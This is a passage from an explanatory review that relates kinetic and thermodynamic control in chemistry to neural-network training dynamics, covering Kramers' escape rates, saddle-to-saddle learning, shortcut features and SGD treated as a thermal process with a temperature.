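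The table also shows that the equilibrium ratio favours S most at low temperatures, where the mixture takes longest to equilibrate. The best temperature for making S is therefore the lowest one at which the products can equilibrate in the time available. Chemists sometimes heat the mixture until it equilibrates and then cool it slowly, which moves the ratio further towards S as long as the products interconvert fast enough to stay near equilibrium.

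If the reverse steps are too slow, the reaction is irreversible in practice and never reaches thermodynamic control, however much more stable S is. Suppose K and S were both 40 kJ/mol more stable and everything else stayed the same. The early and final ratios would not change, but the time constant at 25 °C would be about 140,000 years, so the mixture would stay at 7.5 to 1. If K leaves the mixture altogether, for example as a gas that escapes, its formation cannot be reversed even in principle.

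The choice of reagent can determine whether a reaction is reversible. A strong base removes a hydrogen ion from an unsymmetrical ketone essentially irreversibly, and if the base is also bulky and the temperature is low, it removes the hydrogen that is easiest to reach. With a much weaker base, the removal is reversible, so the more stable product builds up.

Drug chemists often depend on kinetic control. Many drug molecules come in two mirror-image forms with the same free energy, so thermodynamic control, which lets the two forms equilibrate, always gives a 50:50 mixture. Some catalysts give one form with more than 99% purity because they lower the barrier to it more than the barrier to its mirror image.

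Under kinetic control, the most common form of the reactant need not give the most common product. Suppose 90% of A's molecules have one shape and lead to S, while 10% have another shape and lead to K. If the two shapes interconvert quickly and molecules of the rarer shape react 50 times faster, K still forms 5.6 times as fast as S. Chemists call this the Curtin–Hammett principle. To predict the ratio of products, they compare the energies of the two transition states, measured from the same reference energy, rather than the amounts of each shape.

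### Kramers' escape formula

The Eyring equation assumes a molecule that reaches the top of the barrier goes on to the other side. In 1940, the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how a particle jostled by its surroundings gets to the top, and allowed for the chance that it turns back.

In the simplest version, friction is strong enough for the particle to have no momentum of its own. Its position x changes as

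dx/dt = −V′(x) + random noise of strength D,

where V is the potential and D plays the part of temperature. The particle starts in a well with its lowest point at a, and the top of the barrier is at b. If escapes are rare, the probability inside the well has time to settle into the Boltzmann form exp(−V/D), and a small, nearly constant current J leaks over the top. The current is

J = −V′P − D ∂P/∂x,

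where P is the probability density. Multiplying both sides by exp(V/D) turns the right-hand side into a single derivative. Integrating from the well to a point beyond the barrier, where P is close to zero, then gives J. The escape rate is J divided by the probability of being in the well:

rate = D / (∫exp(V/D)dx × ∫exp(−V/D)dx).

The first integral runs over the barrier and the second over the well. Almost all of the first comes from near the top and almost all of the second from near the bottom, so we can replace the potential by a parabola in each place. The result is Kramers' formula:

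rate = √(V″(a)|V″(b)|)/(2π) × exp(−(V(b) − V(a))/D).

The exponent is the barrier height divided by the noise strength, D. For the potential V = x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has wells at −1 and +1, the barrier height is 0.25. The particle escapes about once every 98,000 units of time at D = 0.025 and about once every 660 at D = 0.05.

The prefactor depends on the curvature at the bottom of the well and at the top of the barrier. A narrow well has a large V″(a), and the particle leaves it sooner than a wide well of the same depth because it has less room to move and is pushed back towards the exit more often. Quadrupling the curvature at the bottom of the well doubles the escape rate. A flat barrier top lowers the rate because the particle stays there longer and often falls back.

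Kramers' full treatment includes the friction, which the simple version absorbs into the unit of time. When friction is strong, doubling it halves the rate. When friction is very weak, weakening it further also lowers the rate, because the particle exchanges energy with its surroundings too slowly to build up enough to cross the barrier. The formula requires a barrier several times higher than D, noise of the same strength everywhere, and a force that is the slope of a single potential. The friction must depend only on the present motion. In 1980, Richard Grote and James Hynes extended the theory to friction with memory, which also depends on past motion, because Kramers' version gave rates that were too low for some high, sharply curved barriers. Researchers who apply an escape formula to SGD have to check similar conditions.

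### Why the final ratio does not depend on the route

If the particle can also return from a second well at c, Kramers' formula gives the rate in that direction too. The ratio of the two rates is

(rate from a to c)/(rate from c to a) = √(V″(a)/V″(c)) × exp((V(a) − V(c))/D).

The equilibrium ratio of the two wells' populations does not depend on the height or curvature of the barrier. The exponential factor gives more weight to the deeper well and the square-root factor gives more weight to the wider one, so together they produce the Boltzmann distribution between the wells.

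The same cancellation happened in the two-product model, and it is almost inevitable in a simple chain. Molecules can pass between K and S only through A, so once the amounts stop changing, every step must run equally often in both directions. Lumen Learning uses forward and reverse rate constants in the same way to derive the final product ratio for the reaction of hydrogen chloride with butadiene.

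Detailed balance becomes an extra requirement when there is a loop. Suppose K can also turn directly into S with rate constant k₃, and back with k₋₃. Molecules could then circulate from A to K to S and back to A while the amounts stayed constant, like the walker on the ring of three states. At equilibrium there is no such circulation, which requires

k₁k₃k₋₂ = k₂k₋₃k₋₁.

The two sides of the equation are the products of the rate constants in each direction round the loop. A catalyst that opens the direct route must satisfy this condition. If its rate constant for turning K into S is about one per hour at 25 °C, its rate constant for the reverse must be about 25 times smaller. The time constant then drops from five days to about an hour, but the final ratio of S to K stays at 25 to 1.

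An outside source of energy can break the condition. A lamp would do so if its light turned S directly into K but not K into S. If it converted each molecule of S about once every five and a half days on average, the mixture would settle at 50:50 and stay there as long as the lamp was on. With a brighter lamp, the mixture would contain more K than S. Molecules would keep circulating from K through A to S and back to K, and the free energies alone would not be enough to predict the ratio.

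### When stability predicts the first product

In the reactions described so far, the more stable product dominated only after the products had time to interconvert, but in some solid-state reactions it forms first. When two powders react on heating, several compounds can form where the grains touch, and materials scientists would like to use computed free energies to predict which forms first. One proposal, the max-ΔG theory, is that the first product is the one whose formation lowers the free energy most per atom, whatever the proportions of the powders.

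Szymanski, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the regime of thermodynamic control for solid-state reactions during ternary metal oxide synthesis*, tested whether the product with the largest driving force (the size of the drop in free energy) forms first. They heated 37 pairs of powders while taking repeated X-ray diffraction scans, and recorded the first new compound with three elements. In 14 pairs, one product's driving force exceeded that of every competitor by at least 60 meV per atom (about 6 kJ per mole of atoms), and that product always formed first. Below this threshold, other products often formed first.

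Two reactions of niobium oxide show the difference between thermodynamic and kinetic control. With lithium hydroxide at 450 °C, the driving force was 127 meV per atom for Li₃NbO₄ and 62 for LiNbO₃, and Li₃NbO₄ formed first. With lithium carbonate at 500 °C, it was 35 for Li₃NbO₄ and 30 for LiNbO₃, but the slightly less favoured LiNbO₃ formed first. Changing the proportions of the powders altered the final products but not which product formed first.

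The nucleation barrier formula in the previous section suggests why the gap matters. If the two compounds are otherwise alike, LiNbO₃ could have nucleated first in the hydroxide mixture only if its surface energy was below about 62% of its competitor's, whereas below about 90% would have been enough in the carbonate mixture. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that LiNbO₃ had a low surface energy there because its structure is more like that of niobium oxide, but they did not measure it.

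Szymanski and colleagues call the region above the threshold "thermodynamic control". Organic chemists use that term for reactions whose products have had time to interconvert, but these products have not. A large driving force makes one product nucleate fastest, so rates still determine the early outcome, but stability is a good guide to which rate is highest. Ostwald's rule, which this seems to contradict, is usually about different structures of one substance. Those tend to have similar free energies, while the products here differ in composition. Szymanski and colleagues saw a metastable polymorph in only one of the 37 reactions.

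The first product can also affect the mixture's composition hours later. After three hours at 700 °C, the carbonate mixture, which had formed LiNbO₃ directly, was 87% LiNbO₃. The hydroxide mixture was 62% LiNbO₃, because forming Li₃NbO₄ first had released most of the available free energy and left a driving force of only 32 meV per atom for the next step.

The threshold is tentative because the team chose it after seeing the outcomes of the same 37 reactions, all between alkali-metal and transition-metal compounds. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, 14 successes out of 14 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%. The team also estimated that about 15% of 699,189 possible reactions in a large database lie above the threshold, but this estimate may be too high for little-studied elements, since undiscovered compounds could compete.

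Errors in the computed free energies are another problem. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), 307 pairs of powders had no predicted driving force to react, yet 43 of them reacted at least partly. A reaction can't proceed without some driving force, so the calculations for those 43 pairs were probably inaccurate or left out a product or a gas.

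Karan, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Ion correlations explain kinetic selectivity in diffusion-limited solid-state synthesis reactions*, studied oxides of barium and titanium, where the gaps in driving force are below the threshold. Ba₂TiO₄ has the largest driving force, about 51 meV per atom more than BaTiO₃. It generally appears first in experiments, so driving force can still predict the first product below the threshold, though less reliably. But BaTiO₃ later becomes the main product when the powders contain equal amounts of barium and titanium.

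To predict this later course, Karan and colleagues simulated the reactions twice, first using free energies and a rule of thumb for when solids start to react, then adding computed diffusion rates. For equal amounts of the two oxides heated to 1,500 K, the first version ended with only about 70% BaTiO₃, while the second gave nearly pure BaTiO₃, as in the experiments. In the simulations, every reaction was slow at low temperatures. At intermediate temperatures, differences in diffusion determined which of several similarly stable products formed. At high temperatures, diffusion was fast for all of them, so free energy determined which formed.

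The comparison covers four published experiments on one family of oxides. For one experiment, the simulation produced a compound, Ba₂Ti₉O₂₀, that the experimenters had not found. Karan and colleagues suggest that the experiment ended before this compound could form, but the original report does not give the heating time.

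## Stages and outcomes set by learning speed without noise, from 2013

Molecules need thermal motion to react. Gradient descent on the full training set has no random motion, but it can still go through stages, and how fast a network learns different things can determine which solution it ends with.

### One mode at a time

The stages are easiest to calculate in a linear network, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed one with a single hidden layer. They split the correlation between inputs and desired outputs into modes. Each mode pairs one combination of inputs with one combination of outputs and has a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights are suitably arranged, the modes don't interact. The network then learns each mode through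 two weights, w₁ into the hidden layer and w₂ out of it, and the mode's loss is (s − w₁w₂)²/2.

With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a continuous motion, which theorists call gradient flow:

dw₁/dt = w₂(s − w₁w₂) and dw₂/dt = w₁(s − w₁w₂).

The product a = w₁w₂ measures how much of the mode the network has learned. By the product rule, da/dt = (w₁² + w₂²)(s − a). If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, so w₁² + w₂² = 2a and

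da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve,

a(t) = s/(1 + (s/a₀ − 1)exp(−2st)),

where a₀ is the starting value. It reaches half its final height at t = ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s).

Suppose the data contain two modes with strengths 3 and 1, and both start at 0.001. The strong mode reaches half strength at time 1.33 or so, and the weak one at about 3.45. The loss starts at 5, drops to about 0.5 as the network learns the strong mode, levels off briefly and then falls to zero. If both modes start at one millionth instead, they reach half strength at about 2.5 and 6.9, and the loss stays between 0.45 and 0.5 from about 3.3 to 5.4. Learning is slow at first because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, which is also tiny.

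Real networks start from random weights, which let the modes interfere with one another. When Saxe and colleagues simulated this with 32 input patterns, the network learned somewhat later than the formula predicts, but the curves had much the same shape. They found similar behavior in a network with nonlinear (tanh) hidden units, but warn that this probably depends on the problem.

If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes, the network can't learn them all. Gradient flow could in principle come to rest at any set of modes that fits in the hidden layer, but every set except the strongest modes is a saddle point. The modes the network learns fastest are therefore also the ones that give the lowest final loss. In chemical terms, the kinetic and thermodynamic products are the same, and the only risk is stopping training too early.

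### From saddle to saddle

During the plateau in the two-mode example, the weights are close to a saddle where the network has learned the strong mode but not the weak one. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, conjectured that deeper linear networks with very small initial weights pass a series of such saddles. The first is at the origin, where all the weights are zero. At each later saddle, the network's overall matrix has a higher rank, meaning that it combines more independent modes. They proved only the first passage, from the origin to a saddle of rank one, and for networks with more than three weight matrices they guaranteed it only with a probability of at least one half. In one simulation, a network with four weight matrices learned a matrix of rank three and paused at three plateaus.

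Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain where these saddles come from. When a network with one hidden unit has trained until its loss stops falling, adding a second unit with zero weights leaves the output unchanged and the gradient at zero. But the new unit usually provides a direction in which the loss falls, so the small network's best solution becomes a saddle of the larger one. The same construction works when the units are neurons with ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero), kernels in a convolutional network or heads in an attention layer.

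Training follows this sequence only if the network activates one or a few new units at a time. In linear networks, the different strengths of the modes ensure this. In simplified attention layers, a unit's early growth roughly follows dv/dt = v², whose solution is v = 1/(1/v₀ − t), so a small initial difference between units becomes a large one. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.008, the second has only reached 0.038 when the first reaches 1. The order of activation then depends on the units' random starting values.

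These two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Making all the modes equally strong removed the plateaus between stages in linear networks but only shortened them in the attention model. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus, because random starting values lie closer together when there are more of them, while widening a linear network had little effect.

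Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe the same kind of process as a race between neurons that are still close to zero. Each neuron grows at a rate that depends on how well its output correlates with the remaining error. The first to reach a threshold becomes active, the active neurons adjust until the loss stops falling, and the race starts again with the new error. For modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock), the method predicts that a network learns the periodic components from largest to smallest. The method matches experiments on several types of two-layer network, but the proof that it becomes exact covers only one simple type.

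Early stages can also make later ones faster, much as the metastable steroid crystals in the second section helped the stable form to nucleate. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, assign each target function a "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network must learn to use at once. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of three, while the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of one because the network can learn to use one input at a time. They conjecture that, with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d to the power of the leap, or as d² if the leap is less than two. With 100 inputs, this gives about a million steps for the product and 10,000 for the sum, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

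### Why a plateau is not a metastable state

A network on a plateau is near a saddle and can leave it by moving downhill, so it is not metastable. While a is small, the one-mode equation gives a ≈ a₀exp(2st), so measuring a during the plateau lets one predict when the plateau will end. The escape of a particle behind a barrier can't be predicted this way, because a long wait does not make the particle more likely to escape in the next moment.

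The delay depends on the starting point, as in the first section's saddle example. Making a₀ ten times smaller adds 1.15 units of time for a mode of strength 1. For a particle in a deep well, the exact starting position hardly affects the time it takes to leave, because the particle moves throughout the well many times first.

The two also respond differently to noise. On the surface (x² − y²)/2 from the first section, a particle that starts exactly on the ridge needs noise to leave it, but halving the noise strength D delays its departure by only about 0.35 units of time. In the previous section's double-well example, halving D made the average wait about 150 times longer.

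Plateaus can nevertheless last a very long time, so one that outlasts the training budget is not evidence of a barrier. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated how long a deep network with smooth activations takes to leave the saddle at the origin. The delay depends mainly on r, the number of layers with small initial weights, and hardly on the total depth. In the simplest version, the small weights all have the same size w and grow as dw/dt = w^(r−1). Growing from 0.01 to 0.1 then takes 2.3 units of time when r is 2, 90 when r is 3 and 4,950 when r is 4. Jacot and colleagues had found the same pattern in linear networks where every layer starts small.

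Linear networks resemble Chen and colleagues' peptide rows, which also formed in stages without a nucleation barrier. But the stable rows eventually replaced the metastable ones, while a linear network keeps the first mode and adds the second to it, so its intermediate state is an unfinished version of the final solution.

The order of the stages does not fit the usual reading of Ostwald's rule either, in which the stage with the smallest drop in free energy comes first. The linear network first learns the mode that reduces the loss most. Learning the mode of strength 3 reduces the loss by 4.5, while learning the other mode reduces it by 0.5. This order is closer to that of the solid-state reactions in which the product with the largest driving force formed first.

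### When learning speed determines the final solution

In the examples so far, more training time would eventually have given the full solution. In other problems, many solutions fit the data equally well, and the path of training selects one of them. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the data require only that 3u + v = 1. The loss is (3u + v − 1)²/2. If we write e for the shortfall 1 − 3u − v, gradient flow gives

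du/dt = 3e and dv/dt = e.

When u and v both start at zero, u stays three times as large as v, so training ends at u = 0.3 and v = 0.1. The term 3u supplies 90% of the required total and v supplies 10%, because 3u grows nine times as fast, at a rate of 9e compared with e for v.

Changing the training procedure changes the split:

| Training procedure | Final u | Final v | Share from 3u | Share from v |
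|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal learning rates, starting from zero | 0.30 | 0.10 | 90% | 10% |
| Learning rate of u cut tenfold | 0.16 | 0.53 | 47% | 53% |
| Equal learning rates, v starting at 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 45% | 55% |
| Adam, starting from zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 75% | 25% |

Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so here it moves u and v equally. Cutting both learning rates by the same factor would not change the split. Kunin and colleagues note that, for gradient flow in general, a uniform learning rate changes only how fast the weights move along their path.

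All four procedures end with zero loss. Once 3u + v = 1, the gradient is zero, so the weights stop changing and the split stays as it is. Unlike the kinetic product in the previous section's two-product reaction, the weights cannot return to an earlier state. Even if they could, the loss would not favour a different split. The closest chemical parallel is the drug molecule with two mirror-image forms of equal free energy.

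A Bayesian posterior does not depend on the training procedure. If the prior gives u and v independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data fix 3u + v at exactly 1, the posterior mean for the share from 3u is 90%. This happens to match the first row of the table, but it is the same for every row. The posterior is very broad, with a standard deviation of 95 percentage points. A prior that gave v a variance of 9 would move the mean to 50% without affecting any of the training runs. Making the variance of u ten times smaller than that of v would match the second row, but only by adjusting the prior to fit the optimizer.

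Weight decay would again favour one final solution, because it adds a slight slope to the loss along the line of solutions. With a decay coefficient of 0.001 and the slower learning rate for u, the model would fit the data within a few units of time and then drift back towards 90% with a time constant of about 1,900.

Jacot and colleagues found a similar effect in deep linear networks, where the size of the initial weights determined the outcome. They trained the networks to fill in a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. With large initial weights, training ended at a matrix of almost full rank, and the error on the missing entries was about the same as from predicting zero everywhere, or worse. With small initial weights, training went through the saddles in order of rank, and the error on the missing entries was close to zero. The slower route through the plateaus gave the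 better solution, so an outcome that depends on the path of training isn't necessarily bad.

### How far this reaches in nonlinear networks

Many nonlinear networks don't learn in clean stages. Large random initial weights usually start a network too far from the saddles, so it learns smoothly. Zhang and colleagues show that two-layer tanh networks can leave the first saddle without approaching the next. Rawal and DeWeese find that in deep networks with a single output, several features can leave the first saddle together, in proportions fixed by the data and the target. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot proved in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) that the fastest escape from the origin in these networks favours low-rank matrices. The largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, which guarantees only a factor of two in layer 16.

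The two-weight example suggests a different problem, in which learning one feature quickly reduces the error needed to learn a slower one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this, in a case where frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones. In classification, each example's contribution to the gradient is usually proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. When an early feature has reduced that probability from 50% to 0.7%, the example contributes about 75 times less to the learning of every other feature than it did at the start.

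*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates this with two classes of points in a plane. Shifting the points slightly lets a straight line separate the classes. After the shift, a network with 500 hidden units used only the horizontal position, although a curved boundary arguably fits the data better. Longer training, weight decay, Adam and a different architecture did not change this.

The straight boundary may persist because the curved one is hard to reach, or because the straight one scores better on the objective. A chemist would distinguish these explanations by starting from the other product. The equivalent test here would be to start the network with the curved boundary and check whether it survives further training.

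LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a shortcut can suppress a better rule. In their data, the correct label depends on whether the first two bits of the input differ (the XOR function), so neither bit alone predicts the label. A third bit, the shortcut, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. They used SGD with batches large enough to keep each step close to the average gradient. The shortcut grew exponentially because it is directly correlated with the label. After the network had seen as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy approached 100% on examples where the third bit matched the label and zero on the rest.

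The theorem covers a limited amount of training and assumes that λ shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. The shortcut then leaves almost no error for XOR to correct, much as the first term did in the two-weight example. If λ stays constant, errors remain on a fixed fraction of the examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that the network can then eventually learn XOR while keeping the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

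Training on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the colour also predicts the class, produces something closer to Ostwald's replacement. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that the network learns the colour quickly and the shape of the digit becomes dominant only later. Randomness in the data can keep the colour dominant.

Learning speed may not fully explain such changes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that networks learn roughly the features an ideal data compressor would use. A complex rule takes more bits to describe than a simple one, so the compressor uses it only if it saves more than those extra bits when describing the labels. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time. Correcting its mistakes takes about 0.47 bits per label, so an exact rule that takes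 500 more bits to describe gives a shorter total description after about 1,070 examples. As the training set grew, networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the same order as the ideal compressor.

These experiments vary the amount of data, so they don't show whether the networks favored the simple features or only learned them faster. Changing the learning speeds while keeping the data fixed would be a more direct test. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares several update rules on related problems and describes some responses that the rules share and others that depend on the optimizer. The optimizer-dependent responses suggest that the path of training matters in at least some cases, although optimizers can differ in more than their relative speeds.

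*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that SGD's random steps of finite size can erase or restructure some of the dependence on initial weights that gradient flow might preserve.

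## Stochastic gradient descent treated as a thermal process, from 2017

Gradient flow cannot leave a minimum, but the random batches of SGD keep the weights moving. Around 2017, several groups worked out when this movement resembles thermal motion. When it does, training has a temperature, and the formulas chemists use for equilibrium proportions and escape times apply.

### From random batches to a temperature

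For a network with one weight, a step of SGD is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηL′(θ(t)) + ηξ,

where ξ is the batch's error in estimating the gradient. If the gradient varies between single examples with variance c, the average over m independently drawn examples has an error with variance c/m.

Now count time as the number of steps multiplied by η, so that one unit of time contains 1/η steps. Over one unit, the downhill parts of the steps add up to −L′(θ), whatever the learning rate. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to (1/η) × η² × c/m, or ηc/m. For small η, the weight therefore moves as

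dθ/dt = −L′(θ) + random noise of strength D, with D = ηc/(2m).

(Noise of strength D adds a variance of 2D per unit of time.) This is Langevin dynamics, and it is the same equation as the one for Kramers' particle, with the loss in place of the potential. Setting the probability current to zero gives a stationary distribution proportional to exp(−L/D), so D is the temperature:

T = ηc/(2m).

A higher learning rate raises the temperature because fewer, larger steps average out less of the noise. A larger batch lowers it because each step averages the gradient over more examples.

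In the first section's network with two training examples, c, m and the curvature of the loss are all 1, so the formula gives a variance of η/2. At a learning rate of 0.1 this is 0.05, close to the exact value of 0.053. The approximation fails at a learning rate of 0.5, where the weight spreads evenly between −1 and +1 but the formula gives a bell curve.

With many weights, the distribution exp(−L/T) follows from four assumptions:

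- The steps are small enough for a continuous motion to approximate them.
- The noise is Gaussian, which is plausible when each batch averages many examples.
- The noise is equally strong in every direction.
- The noise is equally strong at every point.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) kept the first two assumptions but let the noise differ between directions and required it to be constant only near one minimum, where the loss is roughly quadratic. The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution around the minimum. In the simplest case, their variance along a direction with curvature a and noise variance c is ηc/(2ma), so each direction effectively has its own temperature. The predicted spread closely matched the measured one in a linear regression on wine-quality data. But that problem has only one minimum, and Mandt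 and colleagues warn that their assumptions often fail early in training, while SGD is still searching for a minimum.

The goal was to use SGD to sample from a Bayesian posterior. For M training examples, the posterior is proportional to exp(−ML), if L includes the prior, so its temperature is 1/M. SGD with learning rate η and batch size m has that temperature when η = 2m/(Mc). With 50,000 examples, batches of 100 and c equal to 1, the required learning rate is 0.004. A learning rate of 0.1 would make the temperature 25 times too high. So even if training reaches thermal equilibrium, SGD samples from the posterior only when the learning rate satisfies this equation.

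Malick (2026) gave a more general analysis that covers losses with many minima. The long-run distribution of SGD again resembles a Boltzmann distribution, with the step size as the temperature.

### The escape formula applied to training

This temperature can be used in Kramers' formula, in which the escape time grows as exp(barrier/T). Suppose a weight has the double-well loss x⁴/4 − x²/2 from the section on chemical reactions, with c and m equal to 1 and a learning rate of 0.05. The ratio of barrier to temperature is 10, and the weight leaves its well about once every 98,000 units of time, or two million steps.

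Doubling the batch size halves the temperature and raises the ratio to 20, so the escape takes about 22,000 times as long, or 43 billion steps. Halving the learning rate also raises the ratio to 20, but the escape takes 86 billion steps because each step is shorter. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves the temperature unchanged. The escape then takes about one million steps, and SGD processes as many examples as before.

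*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) uses the many-dimensional version of the formula, in which the barrier is the height of the lowest pass out of the minimum. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) had already concluded that small batches help SGD escape sharp minima, where the loss curves steeply upwards.

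### Sharp and flat minima

In Kramers' formula, which assumes noise of constant strength, the sharpness of a minimum affects the prefactor but not the exponent. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, argue that sharpness also affects the exponent in SGD.

Near a minimum the average gradient is almost zero, so nearly all of a batch's gradient is noise. For losses based on log-probabilities, the covariance of this noise is approximately the Hessian divided by the batch size. A direction with curvature H therefore has a temperature of about ηH/(2m), which makes sharp minima hotter than flat ones. Xie and colleagues derive the escape time

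τ = (2π/|H_b|) exp[(2mΔL/η)(s/H_a + (1 − s)/|H_b|)],

where ΔL is the height of the barrier, H_a and H_b are the curvatures at the minimum and at the pass along the escape route, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. The derivation assumes low noise, a single likely route and weights that have had time to reach equilibrium near the minimum.

Suppose 2mΔL/η is 20, s is 0.5 and |H_b| is 1. The exponent is 20 for a minimum with curvature 1 and 15 for one with curvature 2, so SGD leaves the sharper minimum about 150 times faster. With constant noise, doubling the curvature along the escape route would make escape only 1.4 times faster.

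Xie and colleagues summarise this as an exponential preference for flat minima under SGD and only a polynomial one under constant noise. But a polynomial preference can be strong when there are many weights. A minimum that is twice as sharp as another in 20 directions has about 1,000 times less volume, and under constant noise it is about 1,000 times easier to leave. In the SGD formula, only the curvature along the escape route matters, because the weights spread equally far in sharp and flat directions.

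To test the theory, Xie and colleagues first compared the gradient noise with the Hessian in a three-layer network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, and found correlations of up to 0.999. They then timed 100 escapes per setting on a standard ten-dimensional test function and in small networks with ten hidden units per layer. The logarithm of the escape rate depended on batch size, learning rate and sharpness as the formula predicts.

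However, the sharpness test adds little for the networks. Xie and colleagues made a minimum k times as sharp by replacing the loss f(θ) with f(√k θ). Multiplying the SGD update for the new loss by √k gives the update for the original loss, at parameters √k θ, with a learning rate k times as high. The test therefore repeats the learning-rate test and doesn't show how SGD ends up in a sharp or a flat minimum of the same network.

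### Equilibrium within a basin and between basins

In the double-well example, the weight takes about 10 steps to settle into a thermal distribution around the bottom of its well, and about two million to leave the well. Suppose 1,000 copies of the network train for 10,000 steps, with 700 starting in the left well. Each copy soon jitters as if at equilibrium, but about 700 are still in the left well at the end. At full equilibrium, each well would hold 500. Someone who measured only the jitter would find a well-defined temperature and might wrongly conclude that the split between the wells was thermal too.

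In a flask under kinetic control, each product is at the temperature of the flask, but the ratio of products is not the equilibrium ratio. SGD can likewise be under kinetic control between basins, as long as it settles within a basin quickly and crosses between basins slowly.

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Three-stage Evolution and Fast Equilibrium for SGD with Non-degerate Critical Points*, proved that these time scales separate in networks with normalisation layers, whose output depends on the direction of the weight vector but not its length. The time scales depend on λₑ, the product of the learning rate and the weight-decay coefficient.

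| Stage | What happens | Time needed, at most proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | Nearly every run falls towards the bottom of the basin it started in | 1/√λₑ |
| Diffusion | The runs spread into a Boltzmann distribution inside that basin | 1/λₑ |
| Tunnelling | Runs leak between basins until the basins also have their Boltzmann shares | exp(C/√λₑ) |

The constant C depends on the loss surface. The temperature in this model is proportional to √λₑ, so the tunnelling time has the Arrhenius form. If λₑ falls by a factor of 100, descent takes up to 10 times as long and diffusion up to 100 times as long. A tunnelling factor of exp(5), about 150, becomes exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹. After diffusion but before tunnelling, each basin holds approximately the share of runs that started in it.

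The proof assumes isolated minima and Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction and at every point. Wang and Wang acknowledge that the minima of most modern networks form connected regions instead, so they also trained a network with about 100,000 weights on MNIST. They did five runs from each of two random starting points, for about two million steps. Runs from the same start stayed much closer together than runs from different starts, which stayed as far apart as unrelated directions, though the losses were nearly the same.

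This is consistent with separate basins but doesn't establish them. The runs could also have been drifting slowly along one connected valley, and because hidden neurons are interchangeable, distant weights may compute almost the same function. In *Fast Mixing of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Normalization and Weight Decay*, Li, Wang and Yu assumed that the minima form a single connected set. They proved that the function computed by the network, though not necessarily its weights, then reaches equilibrium in a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/λₑ, with no exponentially slow stage because there is no barrier to cross.

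### Which directions of a language model are thermal

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, apply the thermal picture to only some of the directions in which a network's weights move. They describe a language model's loss surface as a steep valley with a river at the bottom. The weights reach thermal equilibrium across the valley, where they bounce quickly between the sides, but not along the river, where they drift slowly downhill.

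In a valley direction with curvature a and gradient noise of variance σ², SGD with learning rate η makes the weight fluctuate around the minimum with variance ησ²/(2a). This raises the average loss by half the curvature times the variance, or ησ²/4. The curvature cancels, so sharp and flat directions with equal noise add equally to the loss. The equipartition theorem in physics gives the same result for springs, which all hold the same average energy at a given temperature, however stiff they are.

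If this picture is right, the loss at the end of training should rise linearly with the final learning rate. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained for 10,000 steps while varying only the final learning rate, η. At the higher rates, the loss on unseen text was close to 3.145 + 110η. The thermal part, 110η, is small, reaching about 0.066 at the highest learning rate of 0.0006. From the slope and an estimate of the gradient noise, they calculated that about 5 million directions are thermal, or 4% of the total.

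The straight line is good evidence that part of the loss comes from noise. The count of directions is much less certain, because it depends on the noise being equally strong in all of them, and the team did not check the distribution of the weights in any single direction. They also assumed that changing the final learning rate hardly affects progress along the river. The experiment concerns fluctuations inside one valley, so it can't show whether the model ever crosses a barrier into another.

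The valley can also slow the drift along the river. At a point y on the river, the free energy is the height of the riverbed plus (T/2) ln a(y) for each valley direction, up to a constant. If the valley narrows downstream, its sharpness a rises, and noise pushes the weights upstream even though the riverbed slopes down. If all 5 million valley directions became twice as sharp, the free energy of GPT-2 small would rise by about 0.05 at a learning rate of 0.0006. Liu and colleagues tested for this effect by training at three learning rates and comparing the losses after the same total movement. The losses nearly agreed, so the effect was weak, at least early in training.

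### Temperature under Adam

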